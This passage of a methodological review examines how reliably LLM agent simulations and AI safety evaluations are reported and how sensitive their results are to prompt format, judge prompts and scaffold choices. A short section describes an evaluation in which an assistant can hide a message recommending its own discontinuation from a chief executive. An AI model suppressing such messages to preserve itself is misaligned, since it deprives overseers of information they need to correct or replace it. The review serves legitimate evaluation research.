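| Version | Runs that settled on M (of 20) | Average round of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 16.1 |
| Memory as a narrative | 9 | 15.6 |
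| Memory as JSON (a data format) | 6 | 17.6 |
| Oldest interaction first | 9 | 19.9 |
| Score since the start, not over five rounds | 7 | 14.9 |
| Every agent paired in every round | 11 | 19.4 |
| Random letter after one unreadable reply | 7 | 15.3 |
| Model addressed as a player | 20 | 5.3 |

Only the last version clearly differs. It tells the model that it is playing the game, whereas the original paper asks the model to predict what a player will do. Someone who missed the instruction to predict would probably write the last version, since it is the natural way to describe a game. Their share of runs settling on M would be 1.00 instead of 0.35, and their agents would agree three times as fast.

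The other six versions are defensible readings of the paper's main text, and chance could explain the differences between their results and the baseline. But with only 20 runs, the results are imprecise. The baseline's 95% confidence interval is 18% to 57%, and none of the seven results, including the baseline, is statistically distinguishable from 50%. An 80% chance of detecting a real change from 35% to 55% would require about 95 runs per version. The test shows that one instruction has a very large effect, but it can't rule out effects from the others. The exception is the rule for unreadable replies, which the program used too rarely for it to matter much.

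Downes and colleagues also questioned the language model directly, outside the game, with seven invented histories. With no history, it chose M in 68% of the baseline calls and 59% of the calls that addressed it as a player. The second version settled on M in every run of the game, although these calls suggested it would do so less often. Testing agents one call at a time could therefore mislead evaluators about how a group will behave.

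The results apply to this reconstruction, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the original models, a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply instead of 6. The original limit left almost no room to reason before answering. The original settings are in a supplement, and Downes and colleagues cite their own departures from them as an example of how easily readers miss such details. They also couldn't detect interactions between choices, because they changed one choice at a time instead of running all 64 combinations.

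### What published simulations leave out

Downes and colleagues then read 28 papers on simulations with language-model agents, published from 2023 to 2026. For each item, they asked whether someone with only the paper and its linked materials could set it without guessing. They scored the item 2 if so, 1 if the paper only partly specified it, and 0 if the paper did not specify it.

Of the 306 scorable binding and resolution items, 236 (77%) scored below 2. No paper fully specified its main call. The papers described prompts better than parsing, with 62% of binding items scoring below 2, compared with 96% of resolution items. The rule for retrying after an unreadable reply was completely missing in 85% of cases, and the failure rate was completely missing in 93%. In total, the papers left 705 choices open, or about 25 per paper.

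Papers that drew conclusions for policy described their simulations less well than papers about social mechanisms did. On a scale from 0 to 2, the policy papers averaged 0.72 for the items in their main call, compared with 1.00 for the others. The groups are small (9 and 11 papers), and simulations for policy tend to be more complicated, so the difference may not reflect carelessness.

One person did all the scoring with a new set of criteria, and nobody checked whether a second person would agree, so the 77% is a rough figure. It also includes items that were partly specified, and many of the open choices may be harmless, as the rule for unreadable replies was in the naming game. No experiment has yet had some people rebuild a simulation from an ODD+LLM description and others from an ordinary paper. Downes and colleagues needed only one configuration file and a results section to meet the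 standard in their own study, but they haven't measured how much work it would take other authors.

### The same persona in three formats

ODD+LLM requires the exact text of a persona to be reported because the text's layout alone can change an agent's behaviour. The main evidence comes from *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which language models played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

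Ye and colleagues gave every player the persona of a strategic participant who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. They wrote the persona as plain prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version, about as often with the table, and 23.0% of the time with the list.

The largest difference between any two formats was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek's largest difference was between prose and the table. Its difference between prose and the list was 1.3 points, compared with 75.2 for GPT-5.2.

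The prose and list formats differed slightly in wording as well as layout. The prose begins "You are a strategic participant", while the list ends with an instruction to "stay strategic and competitive". The program also counted a reply as a defection if it was still unreadable after one retry. A format that produced more unreadable replies would therefore make the agents look less cooperative, which is why ODD+LLM includes the failure rate among the items to report.

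Other changes had smaller effects. Describing cooperation in moral terms raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, and varying how the game's history was presented to it shifted cooperation by at most 6.2 points.

### Interaction can amplify or reduce an effect

Agents react to each other, so a small change in one agent's behaviour might grow. To measure this, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one copies its opponent's previous move. They averaged the size of the format's effect over these four opponents and compared it with the effect when two copies of the model played each other.

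| Model | List or prose: simple opponents (points) | List or prose: two copies (points) | Table or prose: simple opponents (points) | Table or prose: two copies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

For the list and the prose, interaction amplified the effect in three models and reduced it in DeepSeek. For the table and the prose, it reduced the effect in GPT-5.2 and Claude, amplified it in Gemini and made no detectable difference in DeepSeek. Interaction therefore does not always make a simulation more sensitive, even with the same model.

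The prompt, as well as interaction, may explain the difference between the two kinds of game. In games against simple programs, the prompt described the opponent as following a fixed, unknown policy. In games between copies, it described the other player as a model with the same prompt framing. A strategic player could reasonably treat these opponents differently even on the first move, before any interaction. Using the same description of the opponent in both kinds of game would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of interaction.

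A second simulation had 100 agents discuss AI regulation on a social network for 15 rounds. When the personas were changed from bullets to prose, the share of reposts and replies that stayed within a group of like-minded agents fell by 5.1 points with GPT-5.2 but rose by 7.2 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A researcher's choice of model could therefore determine whether this edit appears to weaken or strengthen echo chambers.

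Rewording the prompt changes some results but not others. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested whether agents adopt the majority opinion, using five prompt introductions and three models. The agents did so every time, though the wording affected whether a group could get stuck in either of two opinions. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) simulated people who inject drugs under two housing conditions and checked whether paraphrasing the prompt changed the direction of housing's effect. For overdoses, the direction stayed the same in all 224 simulated profiles with DeepSeek V3.2, 49% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32% with GPT-OSS-120B. For injecting in public, it stayed the same in all profiles with Claude and 75% with DeepSeek, so no model was the most stable on every outcome.

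### The audit card

Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a simulation's sensitivity before making claims based on it. They provide TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), which lists things to vary, and the Social Simulation Audit Card, which sets out a procedure.

TRAILS separates changes to the simulated system from changes to how the program presents it to the language model. Changes to the system include using another model, a longer memory or a different social network. Changes to presentation include rearranging the layout of a persona, reordering the instructions and renaming the agents. Neither category covers how results are measured, including the choice of judge.

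The card has five steps:

1. State the claim and what must remain true for it to survive, such as the direction of an effect or its size within a set tolerance.
2. For each planned change, decide whether it is "context-relevant", meaning that it corresponds to something real in the situation being modelled. How closely like-minded people are connected is relevant to an echo chamber. Whether a persona has bullet points is not.
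3. Before seeing any results, write down the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the criterion for keeping the claim.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect, and whether the claim met the criterion.
5. Give one of four verdicts.

A claim is *robust* if it meets the criterion under every change tested, with enough runs and changes to judge. It is *scope-limited* if it holds only under some of the relevant conditions, and *implementation-sensitive* if an irrelevant choice substantially alters it. The verdict is *inconclusive* if there is too little evidence or the evidence is too imprecise.

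Ye and colleagues applied the card to their own results for GPT-5.2. The claim that agents cooperate stably was implementation-sensitive, because changing the layout of the persona overturned it. The claim that an echo chamber forms was inconclusive, because they hadn't specified how strong the grouping had to be to count as one. The echo chamber result usefully demonstrates the third step, since even 30 runs per condition could not settle the claim without a criterion.

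The second step depends heavily on judgement. Ye and colleagues treat the probability that an agent is active in a given round as irrelevant to echo chambers. But real people also differ in how often they post, so another researcher could reasonably call that probability relevant. A claim that failed only when agents were less active would then be scope-limited, which sounds much less damaging than implementation-sensitive.

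An audit's results can also change. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported that with GPT-5.2 the number of posts agents saw affected the echo chamber, but their probability of being active did not. The October results for the same model showed the reverse. Differences in the settings or the statistical tests may explain the reversal, but it is a good reason to repeat an audit when the simulation changes.

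The May paper also answers the objection that audits cost too much, by matching the audit to the claim. Researchers who use a simulation only to generate hypotheses can check a few prompts, seeds and models. Those who claim to explain a social mechanism need to test more of the design, and those who give policy advice need the most evidence. This is sensible, but the review by Downes and colleagues suggests that policy papers may currently be the hardest to audit.

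### Varying several choices together

Both groups changed one choice at a time. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) came closer to a global sensitivity analysis by running a simulated social network 595 times with randomly drawn settings. For the main analysis, they varied seven choices, including the language model, the number of agents, the shape of the network and whether agents could see their own answers to opinion surveys.

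The choice of language model explained 26.6% of the variance in how easily a classifier could recognise the conversations as artificial, and 9.0% of the variance in how far the agents' consensus changed. Whether agents could see their survey answers explained 26.4% of the first and 2.8% of the second. A news account that always favoured one side had no measurable effect on either.

These shares resemble first-order indices, so they omit interactions, some of which were substantial. In simulations with 1,024 agents, seeing their survey answers made agents who changed their minds 7.5 points more likely to join the majority, but there was no clear effect with 64 or 256 agents. A modeller who tested this choice only in a small simulation would have wrongly concluded that it was safe to ignore. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues didn't calculate total-order indices or separate interactions from random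 variation between runs. They also used only small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the shares may not apply to the larger models in safety evaluations.

### Do these simulations tell us anything about people?

Of the 35 social simulations that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking whether the agents' behaviour looked believable. Sometimes another language model judged believability. Most of the studies relied on a single run. Larooij and Törnberg argue that sensitivity tests show only that a simulation behaves consistently, and that researchers also need to compare it with data about the people it represents.

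Cost is part of the reason for so few runs. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a modest simulation with 100 agents cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, so varying two parameters over 1,000 runs would cost $5,000. With the more capable GPT-4.1, a run cost $100 and the same experiment would cost $100,000 (their paper gives $500,000, apparently by mistake).

Comparing averages with human data isn't enough either. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 studies and found that most checked whether average behaviour matched people's, while fewer checked the spread. The studies that checked the spread usually found the simulated population less diverse than the real one. This could matter a lot in a model like Schelling's, where a few intolerant households may start a chain of moves. Giving the agents more information doesn't necessarily help. In *Bias Cascade*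 (2026), success at reproducing effects known from human studies depended on the language model and the wording of the prompt, but not on the amount of background information or the number of agents.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) proposes four levels to separate reproducing a human pattern from explaining it. Level 0 is only a simulation. At level 1, the simulation produces a defined pattern, such as polarisation. At level 2, the modeller proposes which parts of the simulation correspond to which real causes, and at level 3, there is evidence for that proposal. A level 1 simulation may be good enough for brainstorming, but not for predicting what would happen if a platform changed its recommendation algorithm. Nobody knows whether the algorithm, the prompts or something else in the simulation produced the polarisation.

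Zhao and colleagues also found that papers often mistake evidence about individual agents for evidence about the whole simulation. Showing that an agent remembers facts and talks convincingly does not show that a thousand such agents will polarise for the same reasons people do.

The naming game raises the same doubt about training data as the simulated sellers. Barrie and Törnberg argue that its results are what we would see if the models were reproducing text from their training data, while Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the effect persists under their controls. An ODD+LLM description would help others rerun those controls with the same prompts and parser, but it can't show what a model has memorized from its training data.

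## What would an ODD-style description of a safety evaluation contain?

An ODD-style description of a safety evaluation would contain the safety claim, the simulated world, the order of events in a run, the exact text of every prompt, and the rules for reading and judging the replies. Most of ODD's seven elements suit an evaluation in which an agent acts over many turns, but several are almost empty for a test with one prompt and one response. No published ODD description of a safety evaluation seems to exist, so the mapping below is only a proposal.

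### The seven elements

| ODD element | Counterpart in a safety evaluation | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | The safety claim, and the results that would count for and against it | Needs redefinition |
| Entities, state variables and scales | Target model, simulated people, tools and files; message history; turns and limits | Unchanged |
| Process overview and scheduling | The loop of turns and tool calls | Unchanged, but trivial for single responses |
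| Design concepts | What the model can see, what is random, what the evaluator records | Partly |
| Initialization | The test item, the system prompt and the starting files | Unchanged |
| Input data | Live web pages, or messages that arrive during a run | Usually no counterpart |
| Submodels | Prompts, scaffold, parser and judge | Needs redefinition |

Evaluators rarely have real-world patterns to reproduce, since they are measuring the target model itself. They could use this element to state in advance which results would support the claim and which would refute it. For example, they might count a leak rate below 1% in 1,000 runs as support for the claim that an assistant does not leak passwords, and a rate of 1% or more as refuting it. The element could also include checks that the test works, such as confirming that a model trained to obey every instruction leaks passwords often and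 that no model leaks them to a stranger who never asked.

The schedule lists what happens in one turn. Typically, the scaffold assembles the prompt, the model replies, the parser looks for a tool call, the tool runs, and the scaffold adds the result to the history and checks the limits. Suppose the model writes an email containing the passwords on its last permitted turn. If the scaffold checks the turn limit before running the tool, the email is never sent, and a scorer that checks only sent emails records a safe run. If the scaffold checks the limit after running the tool, the same reply counts as a leak.

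Among the design concepts, emergence is especially useful, because evaluators can easily impose a result without noticing. If the system prompt tells an agent to protect its position by any means, the evaluator has imposed at least part of any sabotage that follows. Objectives, learning and prediction are harder to fill in. A modeller writes an agent's objective, but an evaluator may be trying to find out whether the target model has aims beyond its instructions. The evaluator can report only the goal in the prompt.

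ODD's "Input data" element covers only material that arrives from outside during a run, such as live search results. Evaluators are likely to misread the term, as did the early ODD users who listed their parameters under it. A benchmark's dataset belongs under initialization, because each test item is the starting condition of a run.

The submodels would take up the most space. In Schelling's game a submodel is a rule of a sentence or two, but in an evaluation it is mostly text that the author has to copy word for word, plus the code for the tools and the parser. ODD+LLM's record for each call to a language model would fit here. The author would have to leave the target model's own rules blank.

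### One agentic evaluation written out

The UK AI Security Institute's *Propensity Inference* includes a simulated workplace in which an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see. One message recommends discontinuing the assistant, and the assistant can suppress it. Many readers will know an evaluation only from a summary this short. The next table arranges the summary and the study's main design facts under ODD's elements, and lists what someone who had read only the summary would have to guess.

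| Element | Known from the summary | The reader has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | To find which features of a situation make misbehaviour more likely | Which results would have counted against an effect |
| Entities, state variables and scales | An assistant, a chief executive, and messages, one of them a threat to the assistant | Whether anyone can reply; what the assistant can look up; what it remembers |
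| Process overview and scheduling | The assistant decides which messages to pass on | Whether messages come together or one by one; the turn limit; whether a decision is final |
| Design concepts | Twelve features vary at random, including goal conflicts and the threat of replacement | How strongly the instructions suggest suppression; the sampling settings |
| Initialization | The features include the date, the amount of irrelevant material and the name of the reasoning tag | The number and text of the messages; the levels of each feature |
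| Input data | None mentioned | Whether new messages arrive during a run |
| Submodels | The model writes its reasoning inside a tag | The system prompt; the format for actions; what counts as suppression and who decides; what happens to unreadable replies |

These are gaps in a summary, and the paper or its code may fill many of them. The right-hand column is a reasonable list of what to look for when rebuilding the test.

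The definition of suppression probably matters most. The assistant might put the message at the bottom of a long list or summarise it as "feedback on office software". A strict judge would count both as suppression, while a parser that checks only whether the assistant forwarded the message might count neither.

The description would also state the evaluation's purpose. A reader who did not know that the researchers had revised their environments until some misbehaviour appeared could easily mistake the rate of suppression for an estimate of how often assistants hide messages from their employers.

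Omissions like these have affected how people read real results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a simpler case, a question-and-answer test called the Virology Capabilities Test. In its report on o3, OpenAI gave the model's score as 59%, the same as the older o1's. OpenAI mentioned that the models had to pick a single correct answer, but not how this might affect the comparison. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in a harder format, where they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

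Both models had reached the ceiling of the easier format, which may have hidden real progress. OpenAI could hardly have warned readers that it was departing from the recommended format, because SecureBio published the recommendation later. The two sets of questions also differed slightly.

### What the existing standards require

AI evaluators already have reporting standards. One is STREAM, published in August 2025 for the reports that AI companies release with new models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for describing tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report scores half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and one point for meeting the full version. Information in another document doesn't count, because the aim is to give readers all the evidence in one place.

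*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides 27 questions for describing a benchmark rather than a particular run of it. The questions cover who made the benchmark, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is.

The other two are from 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collects published results automatically and shows readers which details are missing. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audits academic papers that test language models and proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for such papers. It first appeared in May, and the current version dates from September.

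NIST, the US standards agency, is also drafting practices for testing language models and agents. Its call for comments on the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is open until 31 March 2026.

| | STREAM | Eval Factsheets | Evaluation Cards | VERSIO-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Brief description; for full credit, how they were designed and, if possible, examples | One step of the procedure | A field for the template, not part of the minimum | Prompting strategy |
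| Scaffold | Scaffold, tools and environment; naming an open-source scaffold is enough | Only as part of the procedure | Test software, plan and limits, for agents | Tools, agent framework and multi-turn structure |
| Sampling | Strategy; for full credit, temperature, resource limits and number of runs | Temperature, top-p and maximum length | Temperature and maximum length | Sampling settings and runs per item |
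| Judge | Model, instructions and agreement with other graders; for full credit, an example prompt | Model, prompting strategy, temperature and agreement | Judge settings, where available | No item |
| Parse failures | No item | Post-processing step | Not part of the minimum | No item |
| Model version | Versions tested, match with the released version, active safeguards | Left to the model's own documentation | Standardised model name | Exact identifier, provider, access method and dates |
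| Rationale | Why the test suits the threat; why the method departs from the recommended one | Purpose, validation and limitations | Benchmark's goals and limitations | Why the authors chose this tier of model |
| Measured compliance | 7 of 23 criteria met by none of three company reports | Not measured | 96.5% of results lack a basic setting | 1.18% of papers disclose every applicable setting |

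(Top-p is a sampling setting that limits the draw to the most probable tokens.)

Parse failures get the least attention, although they can change a result by several points, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6 in Gringras's map-reduce tests. STREAM covers refusals but doesn't specifically mention parse failures. It does require authors to flag non-obvious scoring details that could affect results, so a careful author would report parse failures there, but others might overlook them.

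A completed form may still contain little detail about procedure. Bordes and colleagues recommend documenting a judge's model, prompting strategy and temperature. Their own example for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, lists GPT-4 as the judge but omits its version, prompt and temperature, and describes the procedure in three short steps. The form links to the paper and the code, and the reader would have to look there for the rest.

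STREAM allows reports to name a well-known open-source scaffold. This saves space but has a similar weakness, because the same scaffold can run with different prompts, tools and software versions.

### How much evaluators disclose

Reed and colleagues compared STREAM with OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three date from spring 2025, before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, eight of them fully. Individual tests met a much smaller share. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and no test in Google's report met more than 5 of 19.

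None of the reports gave an example question, enough detail about how the testers drew out the model's full abilities, or the results that would have changed the conclusion. In ODD's terms, they were weak on initialization, submodels, and purpose and patterns.

All three assessors had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing. They chose companies that already published a lot, so typical practice at the time was probably worse.

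Ghosh and colleagues cover far more results, about 102,000 for 5,816 models. They treat a result as repeatable in principle if its record includes the temperature and the maximum output length. For agents, the record must also name the test software, the evaluation plan and the limits on a run. Although this standard is modest, 96.5% of the results did not meet it, and every agentic result lacked both the plan and the limits.

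A field can be missing from a record even if the evaluator disclosed the setting. Much of the collection comes from leaderboards and automatic converters, so a temperature given in a paper's appendix could easily be left out. The tool's website, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, gives 78% instead of 96.5% for a larger collection. The share evidently depends a lot on which results are in the collection or how the tool counts them.

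Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to read the full text of 4,766 academic papers, mostly in applied fields such as medicine and education. Papers disclosed prompting strategy more often than any other setting, in 71.9% of the cases where it applied. Only 21.2% of papers on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on, and only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools disclosed whether the model had tools. The evaluation date appeared in 18.4% of papers. Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every setting that applied, though the share rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026.

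Even the 71.9% figure overstates how well the papers reported their prompts, because describing a strategy ("we used zero-shot prompts", meaning prompts without worked examples) is much easier than printing the prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals, which found that 96.9% gave the model version but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt. Neither audit was about safety evaluations, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not check whether papers identified the judge they used.

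### What ODD would add, and what it would repeat

ODD's fixed order would help least, because STREAM and Eval Factsheets already have fixed categories. Another arrangement would help readers only if most evaluators adopted it, and ODD has spread slowly outside the life sciences.

ODD's description of the process would be a bigger gain. None of the four standards requires authors to list the events of a turn in order. VERSIO-AI has an item on multi-turn structure, and Bordes and colleagues divide an evaluation into seven steps, from selecting inputs to statistical analysis. An author could follow both and still not say whether the scaffold checks the turn limit before or after it runs a tool. ODD has a stricter aim than the other standards because it is meant to let a stranger rebuild the program from the description. Whether it would achieve this for evaluations is unknown, since few people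 have tested it properly even for simulations.

Delta descriptions would be useful because companies repeat evaluations on each new model, often with small changes. A delta might read: "As in version 3, except that the target model is the June snapshot, the limit is 60 turns instead of 40, and the judge has a new prompt." A reader can see that the other changes, rather than the new model, might explain a lower harmful rate. To find out, the evaluator could rerun the old model with the new limit and judge.

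A related rule in STREAM requires authors to report and justify any departure from a benchmark's recommended method. Reed and colleagues say OpenAI did this well for ProtocolQA by explaining that it had replaced multiple choice with open answers. A delta would extend this practice to changes between a company's own tests.

An ODD-style description would also help when different organisations run the same benchmark. Ghosh and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Chance may explain some of these differences, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. To explain the rest, readers could start with a list of what each organisation did differently.

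ODD also encourages authors to give reasons throughout, whereas the other standards require reasons for particular decisions. For instance, explaining the turn limit would show whether the evaluator chose it to match real use or to save money.

Much of the remaining content would repeat what evaluators who follow STREAM already report, such as the model version, the number of test items, the judge and, for full credit, the temperature. An ODD would also leave out a lot that readers of a safety result need, including confidence intervals, human scores for comparison and the evaluator's ties to the developer. It describes a study's materials, so it could not replace a standard for reporting results.

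Even a complete description of the tests in a safety evaluation does not tell readers how the model's scores compare with those of human experts. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six.

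### The cost in length

An ODD usually takes 5 to 10 pages, so a company that publishes a dozen evaluations with each new model could need 60 to 120 pages, which its staff may have to write just before a release. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work STREAM requires for this reason. They provide a three-page template, and many criteria took only a few sentences in their sample answers. The three core items of VERSIO-AI take about 500 characters, although the published versions of the checklist differ on which items are essential.

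Ghosh and colleagues object to checklists in general, and their objections would also apply to an ODD for evaluations, since it would be another form to fill in. They argue that filling in forms by hand is tiring, that teams record the same facts several times, and that few people have adopted such documentation.

ODD's shorter formats partly answer this objection. Evaluations that share a scaffold can share one nested description of it, and a repeated evaluation needs only a description of what changed (a delta). The company's report would then contain a summary, and a supplement would contain the full text. This seems to conflict with STREAM, which gives no credit for information in another document, but the conflict is manageable if the report includes everything STREAM covers and the supplement adds only what a replicator also needs, such as complete prompts and the order of events in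 a turn.

Software could write much of the supplement. Ghosh and colleagues already import records from Inspect and other testing frameworks. A good log contains the prompts, settings and limits the program actually used, which avoids the old problem of modellers describing what they think their program does. People would still have to write the purpose and the reasons, as they do with the tool that generates NetLogo code from an ODD-like form.

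### Test content that should not be public

Publishing an evaluation in full can ruin it. Once the test items are on the web, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. This is called contamination, and it makes a good score weak evidence of how a model handles new situations. Some content is also dangerous in itself, such as detailed questions about pathogens or prompts that reliably get past a model's safeguards.

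ODD would make both problems worse, because replicators need exact wording. "We gave the judge an expert persona" would have accurately described two of Zhang's prompts that produced very different harmful rates.

The usual answer is tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, an international group of government bodies that work on AI evaluation, distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the results. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can get more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the details of any weaknesses to fix them.

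An ODD can be divided fairly well according to who may see each part. The purpose, entities, schedule and parser can usually be public. The complete test items and any dangerous parts of the grading instructions would go to trusted bodies, and the developer would also get the records of successful attacks. This division fails when the scaffold is the attack, as in a test that automatically searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The public description would then have to stay vague about the most important submodel.

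Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one example question even from a private test, with sensitive words such as the name of a pathogen blacked out. Publishing one question risks much less contamination than publishing the whole set, and it shows readers whether the test requires recall of facts or detailed planning. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described one private test only as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps towards making them, so readers could not tell which of these the test required.

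When details must stay secret, STREAM accepts a statement from an independent party that has seen them. Companies may also want this option for commercial reasons, since their methods for getting the best performance from a model can be valuable. Such a statement is useful, but readers have to trust the independent party's judgement, and reading a description is a weak test of whether it is complete. The party could test this better by rebuilding the evaluation from the description and comparing its results with the original ones.

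The AAIMES Network proposes keeping part of each test set private to guard against contamination. If a model does much better on the public items than on similar private ones, it has probably trained on the public ones. The right proportion to keep private is unsettled, but the network thinks it has to be large, because developers can use released items to generate similar ones for training. Contamination causes an additional problem for tests of what a model chooses to do, such as the chief executive's inbox. A model trained on descriptions of the scenario may recognise it as a test and behave better than it would in real use.

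Evaluators who withhold their prompts and test items could still publish a cryptographic hash of the text, a short code computed from it that changes if a single character changes. Readers could then compare the hashes to confirm that two results came from the same prompts and test items without seeing the text.

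## How would a global sensitivity analysis of a safety evaluation be run, and what would it cost?

An evaluator would run the same test under many planned configurations, estimate how much of the variation in results is due to each choice, and report the full range of results. The evaluator would also have to decide which prompts count as equivalent, which is harder than paying for the runs. A test with single responses and an LLM judge can cost less than $100. An agentic test could cost from about a thousand dollars to tens of thousands, depending on the design.

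### The six steps

1. State the conclusion precisely enough for a result to contradict it. It might be a rate (12% of responses are harmful), a ranking (one model is safer than another) or a threshold (an agent leaks passwords in fewer than 1% of runs).
2. List the factors and their levels. A choice belongs on the list if another competent evaluator could have made it differently without changing the question. Every level should be an option that someone might really use, because absurd options inflate the variation.
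3. Choose a design. A full factorial is best if the evaluator can afford it. Otherwise, the evaluator can run a fraction of the combinations, a random sample of them or a Morris screening.
4. Repeat at least some configurations, to separate the effects of the factors from chance.
5. Estimate the first-order and total-order indices, and the share of the variance due to chance.
6. Report the average, the lowest and highest results, and the share of configurations in which the conclusion holds, as well as the indices.

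Which factors matter depends on whether the conclusion is about the models' harmful rates or their ranking. If a strict judge adds five points to every model's harmful rate, the rates are wrong but the ranking stays the same. This distinction comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that studies how well a score generalizes to other acceptable conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, explains that the error in a ranking includes only effects that change the order, while the error in an absolute score also includes effects that move all the scores up or down.

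Repeated runs matter because chance can look like an effect of the prompt. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using 10 prompts and running each combination of model and prompt 100 times. Differences between runs of the same model and prompt explained 11% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 34% of the variance in their number. The prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% in the number of ideas, so a sensitivity index estimated for one outcome may be useless for another.

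### A worked example with 12 judge prompts

Zhang published enough data to do the fifth step by hand. The table gives the percentage of DeepSeek V3's responses that counted as harmful under each of the 12 judge prompts.

| Type of prompt | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona | 15.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 20.6 |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 21.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 | 24.7 |
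| Whole response, expert persona | 29.0 | 23.0 | 37.4 | 29.8 |
| Whole response, no persona | 31.8 | 20.3 | 37.5 | 29.9 |

The mean of all 12 rates is 26.24. If we subtract it from each rate, square the differences and add them up, we get 848.8, which we can divide among the factors.

The six claim-by-claim prompts average 22.65 and the six whole-response prompts average 29.83. Each average is 3.592 from the overall mean, so structure accounts for 12 × 3.592² = 154.8 of the total sum of squares. The prompts with a persona average 25.22 and those without one average 27.27. Each average is 1.025 from the overall mean, so the persona accounts for 12 × 1.025² = 12.6.

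For the interaction, we add up the squared distances of the four means in the right-hand column from 26.24 and multiply by 3, because each mean covers three prompts. This gives 179.2. Structure and persona account for 167.4 of that, which leaves 11.8 for the interaction. The effect of wording is the sum of the squared distances of each rate from the mean of its own row, which is 669.6.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share of total |
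|---|---|---|
| Structure | 154.8 | 18.2% |
| Persona | 12.6 | 1.5% |
| Interaction of structure and persona | 11.8 | 1.4% |
| Wording within each type of prompt | 669.6 | 78.9% |
| Total | 848.8 | 100% |

The shares for structure and persona are first-order indices. The share for wording is a total-order index, and it also includes any randomness in the judge, because Zhang ran each prompt only once.

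The 18.2% for structure is weak evidence that structure matters. Twelve results allow 11 independent comparisons, and structure is one of them, so its share would average about 9% even if it had no effect. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.2.

Version 3 has the highest rate in every row. If the version number were a factor, it would explain 73% of the variance, although it is only a label. The "seasoned content safety specialist" persona can't be the whole explanation, because the version 3 prompts without a persona were just as strict. Something else the version 3 prompts share may be responsible, or the pattern may be a coincidence, since the same version would have the highest rate in all four rows by chance one time in 27.

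In the last step, a report would give the average rate as 26% and the range as 13% to 38%. The claim that more than 10% of the responses are harmful holds under all 12 prompts, but the claim that fewer than 20% are harmful holds under only three. The standard deviation between prompts is 8.8 percentage points, while the usual standard error for a rate of 26% on 400 requests is 2.2 points. A report based on one prompt would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty.

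### Using the variances to plan a better evaluation

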